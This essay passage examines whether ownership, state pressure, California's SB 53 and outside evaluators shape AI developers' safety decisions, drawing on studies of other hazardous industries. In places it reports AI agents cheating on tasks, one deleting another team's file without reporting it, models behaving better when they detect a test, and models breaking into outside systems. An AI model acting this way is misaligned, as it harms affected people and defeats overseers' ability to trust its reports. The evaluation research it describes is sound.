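In October, Anthropic had to explain these disputes to potential investors. It warned in its IPO filing that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company said officials might investigate it, enforce rules against it but not its rivals, or treat it worse when awarding contracts or deciding its staff's visas. It also listed the possible return of export controls and antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

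Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports possible nationalisation as another risk. She counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. Prospectuses usually list risks exhaustively, so the length is a poor guide to how worried Anthropic was, but several of these risks had already occurred that year.

Anthropic told investors it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy. Its new shareholders have a financial reason to want fewer public disputes with the White House. If Anthropic became quieter, outsiders would struggle to tell whether investors, officials or the company's judgement had caused the change.

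### California's law and the 2026 inquiries

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure and does not let the state block a release. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on a new frontier model's risks when they release it. They must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must not punish certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks.

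The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the earlier hypothetical example, the owner stood to gain $400 million by releasing a risky model, so a fine of this size would not have changed the decision. The law could still have an effect by protecting employees and giving investigators a written promise to compare with what the company did.

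The Midas Project tried to use the law this way in February 2026, when it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with High hacking ability. The complaint didn't stop the release, but it led OpenAI to explain that it interpreted the requirement as applying only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

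This kind of enforcement gives companies a reason to promise less. To comply with SB 53, OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework that is narrower than its *Preparedness Framework*. If the state enforces only the narrower document, OpenAI could break a promise in the broader one without necessarily breaking the law, though a false public statement about its safety practices might still be illegal.

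Developers had some influence over how strict the law became. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Anthropic had softened its opposition to SB 1047 after legislators amended it.

California and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, opened inquiries after the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's prospectus lists an inquiry by the commission among its disputes with the federal government. Investigators can demand internal messages and test results. A company that expects this may keep better records or stop a suspicious test sooner.

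Fear of liability could also make companies less open. In August, OpenAI admitted that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That admission is useful to other developers, but also to anyone investigating or suing OpenAI, so lawyers may advise the next company to publish less.

### The NSA and code-breaking research

Officials and developers sometimes disagree about which course is more cautious. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption and reported them to the government. On 2 December 2026 the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

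VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. He says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. *The New York Times* also reported a request to pause. The NSA then disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December mentions neither a request nor a pause. The two companies said that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards to keep models from helping people develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

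The restrictions are safety decisions that the companies made in close consultation with the government. But any developer would have had reason to keep such findings secret, so the NSA's influence is uncertain. Pausing the research would have left less for a spy to steal, while continuing it could give defenders earlier warning of what else they need to replace.

The companies also controlled much of what the government knew. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly. But the known discussions began because the developers reported their findings. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a government with wide formal authority may have little real authority over research that nobody tells it about.

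### Officials who want less caution

The same administration punished Anthropic for restricting a model too much and, within five months, withdrew two of the company's models because they were too available. Developers therefore can't assume that a government that intervenes in safety decisions will always want more restriction, or always less. In December 2025, Trump had also signed an order to discourage state AI laws that conflicted with his preference for lighter regulation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Such a policy threatens laws like SB 53.

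The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. It prefers that developers voluntarily give CAISI a few weeks with a new model before release. Hart and colleagues' case for public control gives some support to the worry about political misuse, because it depends on officials being honest.

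Voluntary testing can't stop a developer that is determined to release a dangerous model. Whether officials should have the power to block a release depends partly on whether a reckless company or a vindictive government seems more likely. Congress could limit vindictive use of that power by setting public thresholds, requiring officials to give written reasons, and letting developers appeal quickly. Anthropic's victory in California shows that courts can resist retaliation, but it came six months after the government acted.

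### Chinese developers and state ownership

China's government has more direct control over releases, and this control does not depend on owning the developers. Since 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Developers therefore make their models refuse many requests. But the assessment concentrates on banned political content, discrimination and legal violations, not on whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. State control can therefore make a developer very cautious about one danger while barely affecting its decisions about another.

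Officials can also delay a model for reasons unrelated to safety, so a delay doesn't necessarily show that a developer was being cautious. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek, a privately owned developer, had postponed a model after trying, with the authorities' encouragement, to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei.

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers installing restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The rules could give officials a say before a developer publishes a new model's weights, though competition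 with the United States would probably influence their decisions as much as safety would.

Local-government funds own shares in Zhipu, but they are not publicly known to have changed a decision about a model. Officials wouldn't need to win a shareholder vote to change one, because the state has other powers.

Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which builds the Falcon models. In 2023 the institute let anyone download Falcon 40B. It first asked commercial users for royalties on larger revenues, then dropped the charge within days. A government that wanted prestige and a domestic AI industry had good reason to spread its model widely, but nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. Meta, which has no state owner, made a similar choice with Llama 2 that July, so Falcon's release is poor evidence that state ownership led to the decision.

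## Do differently owned developers behave differently?

A single pair of similar releases, such as Falcon and Llama 2, shows little about owners in general. Three recent comparisons each score many developers on a common scale. One covers written promises, another covers experts' opinions of safety practices, and the third covers how often models cheat.

### What the scores count

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the written safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that matched the best one on each criterion would have scored 54%.

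Some criteria concern who can challenge a decision. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. The scores rate written commitments, so a company could score well and ignore its framework, or score badly despite taking precautions it never wrote down. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the 12 companies that had published frameworks by then, and none is Chinese.

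The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), using evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. The experts chose how to weight each indicator, and the overall score is the average of the six area scores.

The index is an awkward test of ownership because one of its indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A developer can therefore gain points just for having a trust or a controlling nonprofit. This indicator doesn't explain the ranking, though, because the order stays the same when the whole governance area is removed from the average, with Anthropic at about 2.6, OpenAI at 2.3 and Google DeepMind at 2.0.

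Companies also score higher on the index for being open, because it relies mainly on what they publish and one indicator is whether they answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The five companies that answered took the top five places. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how models behave, including the share of test runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

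Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan, and an OpenAI model came first in this test. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to developers. It publishes the results but keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the test exactly.

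### Scores beside owners

| Developer | Who controls it | Safety index score | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; founders control the general vote | 2.66 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5); 14.1% (Opus 5) |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints every director | 2.28 | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra); 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where two founders have about half the votes | 2.01 | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon); 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
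| Meta | Its founder | 1.32 | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Shareholders, including local-government funds | 0.88 | Between 16.6% and 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Shareholders and a partnership of managers | 0.87 | – |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | 0.65 | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek | Private owners | 0.47 | – |
| Mistral (France) | Founders and private investors | 0.33 | – |

A dash means no figure is given here. Zhipu's figure is a range because Faisal reports only the lowest and highest results for four models with downloadable weights. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, names Zhipu, Nvidia and Moonshot as the developers of such models.

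A trust or nonprofit meant to protect the mission chooses most of the board at Anthropic and OpenAI, and these two developers lead both columns. But the size of the gaps between companies doesn't closely match differences in ownership. Anthropic is further ahead of OpenAI in the index than OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind. The largest gap between companies ranked next to each other is between Google DeepMind and Meta, though founders have great voting power over both.

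Companies have also risen and fallen in the index without a change of control. Meta rose from sixth to fourth between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge throughout. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, which may have lowered its score.

The cheating scores vary even more within a single company. Google's two models in the table are 55 percentage points apart, while its best model is about 7 points behind OpenAI's best. Alphabet owned Google DeepMind when it made both models, so ownership can't explain the difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to an older generation and to Google's line of faster, cheaper models, and either fact might contribute to the gap. Opus 5 also cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon, despite Anthropic's trust.

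### A result that chance produces once in 21 times

Without DeepSeek and Mistral, the index ranks seven developers, two of which, Anthropic and OpenAI, have mission-protecting structures. If structure had no connection with the scores, these two would still take the top two places about 5% of the time, because they are one of 21 possible pairs.

Researchers often treat 5% as the borderline for a noteworthy result, but this figure depends heavily on which companies they include and how they classify them:

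| Change to the comparison | Probability of a result at least this favourable by chance |
| --- | --- |
| None: two protected companies out of seven, in first and second place | 1 in 21 (5%) |
| Add DeepSeek and Mistral as unprotected companies | 1 in 36 (3%) |
| Stop counting OpenAI as protected, because investors and staff own most of its shares | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| Add one invented protected company to the seven, in last place | 16 in 56 (29%) |

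In the last row, the protected companies are first, second and eighth, which adds up to 11. There are 56 possible sets of three places among eight companies, and 16 of them add up to 11 or less. Adding a single company would therefore make a fairly striking result unremarkable.

Combining the measures doesn't solve this. Stelling and colleagues work at or with SaferAI, a nonprofit that also supplied indicators and evidence for the index's section on frameworks, so their ratings overlap with the index's. The cheating test is separate, but it covers several of the same companies. Whatever puts Anthropic and OpenAI near the top of one list could also put them near the top of the others.

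The founders' beliefs, rather than ownership, could explain the scores. People who worry about AI are more likely to set up a trust, pay for safety tests and publish the results. Anthropic's founders did all three, and their company might have scored just as well without the trust. Money and skill could matter too, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also make the strongest models.

A structure that founders hadn't chosen would be a better test. OpenAI comes closest, because California and Delaware attached conditions to its reorganisation in October 2025. Its index grade fell from C+ to C between the next two editions, but the grade covers so many other practices that this is weak evidence against the conditions. Google DeepMind's founders also took AI risk seriously, but it has an ordinary corporate parent, and it came a fairly close third.

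### Promises, behaviour and decisions

How a developer ranks depends on what is measured. Anthropic leads on written promises, but OpenAI's newest models cheat less. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in the material an agent reads. xAI has published a safety framework, but its Grok model cheated in about half of its runs.

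Behaviour scores also depend on whether a model can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a situation designed to tempt it. Adding one line that described the situation as a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line cut the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

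peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, but a wider set of tests in the same post also conflicts with the tracker. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time in those tests and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas Gray Swan measured 4.1% for both. The British government's testers use an automated monitor to find cheating, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. A gap of a few points between two developers is therefore poor evidence of a real difference.

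Companies' decisions have differed less than their scores. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Between 2024 and 2026, all four moved away from earlier bans on military uses of their models. They made these similar changes even though one has a trust, one has a nonprofit and two have powerful founders. Anthropic was an exception when it refused the Pentagon's terms, though it was already supplying the military.

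### What evaluators learn from inside

Public ratings can't cover what a company keeps private. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that tests of a finished model also miss some risks. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. The danger depends partly on whether staff monitor the model and how they respond to warnings. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

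METR's work on Anthropic's models shows how much access matters. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 mainly through the kind of API access that software developers use (METR 2026). It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It had to rely partly on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company didn't intend. METR's reviewers read the internal version, which included material missing from the public one. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit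 to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and considered the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues also concluded from examples Anthropic had withheld from the public that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside. An index based on published documents could not have taken those examples into account. But they had only the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they could have missed problems that Anthropic's staff hadn't written down.

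METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. METR's review may or may not have influenced the timing.

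Even preparing for an outside evaluator can reveal problems. Anthropic's first search for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems missed a set of records. In August, staff collecting material for METR found those records, which showed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

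### The terms of access

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic also gave them company hardware and office space, and cannot veto what they publish about risk. It can still require redactions.

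These redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The report could still state its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which had less access, although it could have blocked that review entirely.

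OpenAI's arrangement spreads narrower tasks across more groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish their findings, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms also cover employee interviews, disputes and conflicts of interest.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, and whether anyone could detect such attempts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the limits of their access, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded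 Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Sam Altman promised in September to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks the pilot falls short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

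Both programmes are at companies with mission-protecting structures, so their findings can't yet show whether developers without such structures monitor their models less carefully. The comparison could even mislead, because a company that gives outside evaluators access may have more published faults than a rival that doesn't.

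## What studies of other hazardous industries found

Unlike frontier AI, older hazardous industries have thousands of similar workplaces. Researchers can therefore compare how injuries changed at workplaces that were sold, short of money or inspected with how they changed over the same years at workplaces that weren't. This removes the effects of national trends and lasting differences between workplaces, but the results can still mislead if, for example, a buyer picks companies that were about to improve anyway.

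### New owners for reactors, factories and nursing homes

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities charged regulated prices based on their costs, so they gained little from running a reactor better. The new owners sold electricity at market prices, and some policymakers feared they would neglect safety to raise profits.

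*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned power changes, which are a sign of malfunction. These events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Workers' radiation exposure also fell at the sold reactors, even though they generated more electricity.

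In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). The size of the improvement is in dispute, but neither analysis found the decline in safety that critics had feared.

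Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them later at a profit. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, followed 395 American workplaces whose parent companies left the stock market in such buyouts between 1997 and 2007. They compared these with 1,583 workplaces of similar size in the same industries. The bought-out workplaces started with about 6.7 injuries a year for every 100 employees. In the four years after the buyout, that rate fell by 0.74 to 1 relative to the comparison group, or 11–15%.

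Government inspectors also found fewer violations after the buyouts, so the drop in reported injuries probably wasn't just underreporting by the new owners. The main weakness is that private equity firms choose which companies to buy. Injury rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the buyouts, but the buyers may still have chosen companies that were ready to improve.

Private equity had the opposite effect in nursing homes. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 4.2 million short-stay patients in American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, a period when private equity firms bought 1,674 homes. The homes took in healthier patients after a buyout, so simply comparing death rates would make the new owners look better than they were.

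To account for differences in how ill patients were, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between each patient and the nearest nursing homes. Patients tend to choose a home close by, and living near one owned by private equity has no visible connection with how ill they are. By this method, private equity ownership raised deaths during the stay and the following 90 days by 11%. Without the correction, the increase was only about 2%. The buyers preferred large homes in cities, so the result may not hold for smaller or rural homes.

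### Why the effects went in opposite directions

Factory and reactor owners could make money by preventing accidents. After an injury, a factory's owner loses working time, pays higher insurance premiums and sometimes faces a fine or a lawsuit. Cohn and colleagues used earlier research on injuries and share prices to estimate that a fall in injuries as large as the one they found would be associated with a 1.2–1.6% rise in a company's value. A reactor's owner loses sales whenever a safety problem forces a shutdown.

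A nursing home's owner has less reason to maintain the quality of care. After buyouts, nursing assistants worked 3% fewer hours per patient, which saved the owner wages. The government pays about three-quarters of an average home's revenue, and Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell mainly in homes that relied most on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people.

Patients and their families also struggle to judge care in advance. Earlier research found that they respond little or not at all to published quality ratings. Gupta and colleagues cite another study in which private equity buyers made nurses more available where nursing homes faced strong competition and less available where they didn't. That fits Hart and colleagues' theory that competition protects quality only if customers can switch, though it suggests that families notice staffing more than ratings.

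The effect of ownership on safety also depends on regulation. Hausman thinks reactors became safer under private owners because a strict regulator could shut down an unsafe plant, so safety problems could cost the owner income. Hausman warns that the result might not hold under looser rules, or at a plant close to retirement, whose owner has few future profits to protect. By contrast, a nursing home whose ratings fell could apparently stay open and profitable.

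The three industries differ in all of these ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most. But the type of owner is a poor predictor of safety by itself, since private equity firms owned both the safer factories and the deadlier nursing homes.

A stock market listing may also affect safety. Gilje and Wittry (2022), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in American coal mines got worse under listed companies, mostly in the mines where productivity rose fastest. The decline was concentrated at mines whose previous private owner had strong local ties. One possible reason is that distant shareholders see a mine's output but don't know its miners, as a local owner might. Part of the decline may also reflect which mines listed companies choose to buy, since they could prefer those with room to speed up production.

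### Tight budgets, booms and profit targets

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower operating profits in one year tended to have more accidents in the next, especially the small and midsize airlines in the sample. Rose used the previous year's profits because accidents are expensive and could lower profits in the year they happen. The study also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, and how much it flew abroad.

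The average airline in the study had about 1.3 accidents a year and a fatal one every six years, so even three decades of records contain few fatal accidents per airline. Poor management could also have reduced both an airline's profits and its safety.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to isolating the effect of money by looking at sudden changes in companies' cash. Injury rates rose with debt and after sudden losses of cash, and fell after sudden gains. A sudden loss is less likely than years of low profit to result from bad management, though it may coincide with other changes, such as a drop in orders.

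This can happen when managers put off spending that nobody will miss for a while. Cohn and colleagues give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in 2005 killed 15 workers and injured 180. In each of the two previous years, managers under pressure to cut costs had removed a replacement pressure valve from the draft budget. Investigators concluded that the old valve's failure contributed to the accident.

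Funders can cause such cuts without owning shares. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain the power to demand changes. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsened after companies broke loan terms, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. These companies are usually in financial trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lenders' demands from the effect of that trouble.

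Having plenty of money doesn't guarantee safety either. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term swings in world metal prices to study American mines. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because each hour spent on precautions meant giving up more revenue. But when a mine received extra cash and had no more to gain from digging faster, injuries fell. A boom usually brings both extra cash and a stronger incentive to produce, and the study found that the incentive generally had the larger effect on safety.

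Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found that injury and illness rates were 5–15% higher in periods when companies just met or barely beat stock analysts' profit forecasts than when companies missed or comfortably beat them. Their data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, with 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017), an article republished by the engineering firm MEC&F Expert Engineers.

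These companies had given employees more work and made unusual cuts to spending that managers could postpone. Both changes support the idea that trying to reach the target caused the injuries. But the forecasts weren't assigned at random, and companies that only just reach their targets may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

Peter Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 supports the same conclusion. Brigham Young University, where Madsen worked, reports that the chance of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% an airline's results were above or below its profit goal. This complicates Rose's finding, because if lack of money were the only cause, airlines far below their goals should be among the most dangerous. Managers may be most tempted to skimp on safety when a small saving could decide whether they reach the goal.

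Attention from investors can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, particularly where internal oversight was weak, and discussed safety more on calls with investors. But Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that many analysts had been following, possibly because leaving the stock market relieved some pressure. Both findings could be true if analysts generally discourage carelessness but make it more tempting when a company is close to meeting a forecast.

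### Directors, chief executives and product recalls

Boards are harder to study than budgets because a director's influence seldom shows up in injury rates. It is easier to study in product recalls, because a company has to decide whether and when to announce each one. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined whether these decisions changed as companies added women to their boards. It covers 4,271 medical product recalls from 2002 to 2013. The recalls came from 92 listed companies, according to INFORMS's *Better Gender Balance in the Boardroom Linked to More Responsive Recall Decisions*.

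The University of Notre Dame's *Female directors are quicker to recall dangerous medical products, study shows* reports that boards with women announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than all-male boards. This was a 35% reduction, which implies that the wait fell from about 80 days to 52. Companies with women on their boards also announced more recalls for minor defects that they might otherwise have hidden. The researchers compared each company with itself as its board changed, which rules out lasting differences between companies as the cause.

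*Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety* (2020) found that serious recalls were faster at companies with at least two women on the board, but not at those with only one. If this is because a lone newcomer struggles to be heard, something similar might apply to other outsiders on a board, such as AI safety specialists, but the study didn't test that. Its main weakness is that a company may appoint women as part of a wider reform, and another change, such as a new head of quality control, could be the real reason for the faster recalls.

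Cohn and colleagues also checked whether injuries fell more after buyouts in which the new owners changed the leadership. Replacing the board's chair, adding directors and appointing the private equity firm's own executives to the board made no difference. If anything, injuries fell less where the owners replaced the chief executive. Owners may be more likely to dismiss a chief executive at a company with deep problems, so this doesn't prove that the change itself did harm.

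In interviews, executives gave more credit to closer monitoring and better data at every level of the company. At one retailer, a partner in the firm that bought it worked various low-paid jobs there to learn how the business ran. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that control depends on information. The new owners may have made workplaces safer by learning more about them, regardless of who sat on the board.

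### Inspections and licence reviews

Safety regulators in California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which let researchers isolate the effect of inspections unusually well. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected group had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to sales, employment or credit ratings.

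The study measures the effect of one more inspection where inspections are already routine. Employers in the comparison group knew that an inspector might come, so they may have taken more care. If a new government halved the number of inspectors, employers everywhere could become less careful, so the 9% figure may understate the harm.

*Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American nuclear licensing, found that reactors took longer to get an operating licence when state governments were more involved in the process. A typical increase in state involvement (one standard deviation) went with a 9% longer wait. During the 1970s, more liberal states became more likely to intervene.

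Reactors that had been through longer reviews later reported fewer safety problems, even after the study adjusted for many other differences. The reviews may have uncovered faults in time to fix them. But review length wasn't random, and a company under close scrutiny might have hired better engineers for unrelated reasons. The study also doesn't track any one regulator through a change of party or a budget cut, so it can't show what effect either would have.

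### Which findings carry over to AI developers

Three differences limit how much these studies reveal about AI.

| | Older industries | AI developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can outsiders count the harm? | Usually: injuries, recalls and airline accidents leave records | Agents cheat often enough to count, but the disasters that safety frameworks cover are too rare |
| Do inspectors have settled standards? | Mostly: hazards such as missing machine guards are well known | Rarely: developers set their own thresholds and keep revising them |
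| Does the company pay for the harm? | Often, through lost output, compensation and insurance | Only partly, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer is worth |

The most serious obstacle is that harm is rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that each release by a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and each release by a careless one has a 2% chance. After 50 releases, the careless developer would still have a 36% chance of having caused no disasters. Even a doubling of the risk could easily go unnoticed, and the workplace studies found far smaller effects.

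Counting near misses instead of accidents gives researchers much more data. In the 1980s, American airlines reported about 29 hazardous incidents for every accident. But Rose warns that careful airlines may report a larger share of their incidents than careless ones, and the same could be true of AI developers. A company that never searched its records for break-ins by its models would have reported fewer of them than Anthropic, which did search.

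Of these industries, nuclear power is the closest to AI on insurance. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that American law then required plants to carry about $660 million of accident cover. Hausman considers a reactor owner's own incentives inadequate because its liability is limited, and gives the regulator much of the credit for safety. In the invented release described earlier, the owner had to face $50 billion of liability before delay became the better choice. An AI developer has a similar limit on what it can pay, but no regulator with settled standards for shutting it down.

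The finding that applies best to AI developers is that owners protect people whose injuries cost them money. This pattern doesn't depend on how often accidents happen. A developer is in a similar position to the factory's owner when its model harms its own customers, but is more like the nursing home's owner when the model harms strangers. None of this is grounds for predicting that a particular type of owner will be safer.

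The findings on money also carry over fairly well, at least in direction. An AI developer can put off monitoring or security work, as BP put off its valve, and will usually face no consequences for a while. The mining study is the most relevant because the leading developers have a lot of cash and a large reward for moving fast. Its findings suggest that Amodei is right that having money can make a company more patient, but that the reward for speed may outweigh this effect. The studies of profit targets would become relevant to Anthropic once analysts start forecasting its earnings, particularly when those earnings are close to a forecast.

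Wowak and colleagues' finding applies mainly to flaws that a developer has already discovered. A recall begins with evidence that a product is dangerous, whereas the directors of an AI developer often have to judge a model before it has harmed anyone. The finding might help predict how quickly a board would withdraw a model after a serious jailbreak, but not if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can't recall them.

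Levine and colleagues' result holds only where an inspector can tell whether a company is meeting a standard. An evaluator can check whether an AI developer monitors all of its test runs, protects its model weights and follows its own safety framework, and inspections might well improve these practices. But there is no comparable standard for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Inspectors in California could also fine companies, while CAISI can't penalise a developer whatever its budget.

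The method may be more useful than the 9% figure. There are too few developers to compare randomly inspected ones with the rest, but each runs thousands of tests and has many internal teams. Evaluators with internal access could randomly choose which tests or teams to examine closely, then compare how often staff skipped a required safeguard in those and in the rest. This would measure precautions rather than disasters, but it would give researchers enough cases to learn something within months.
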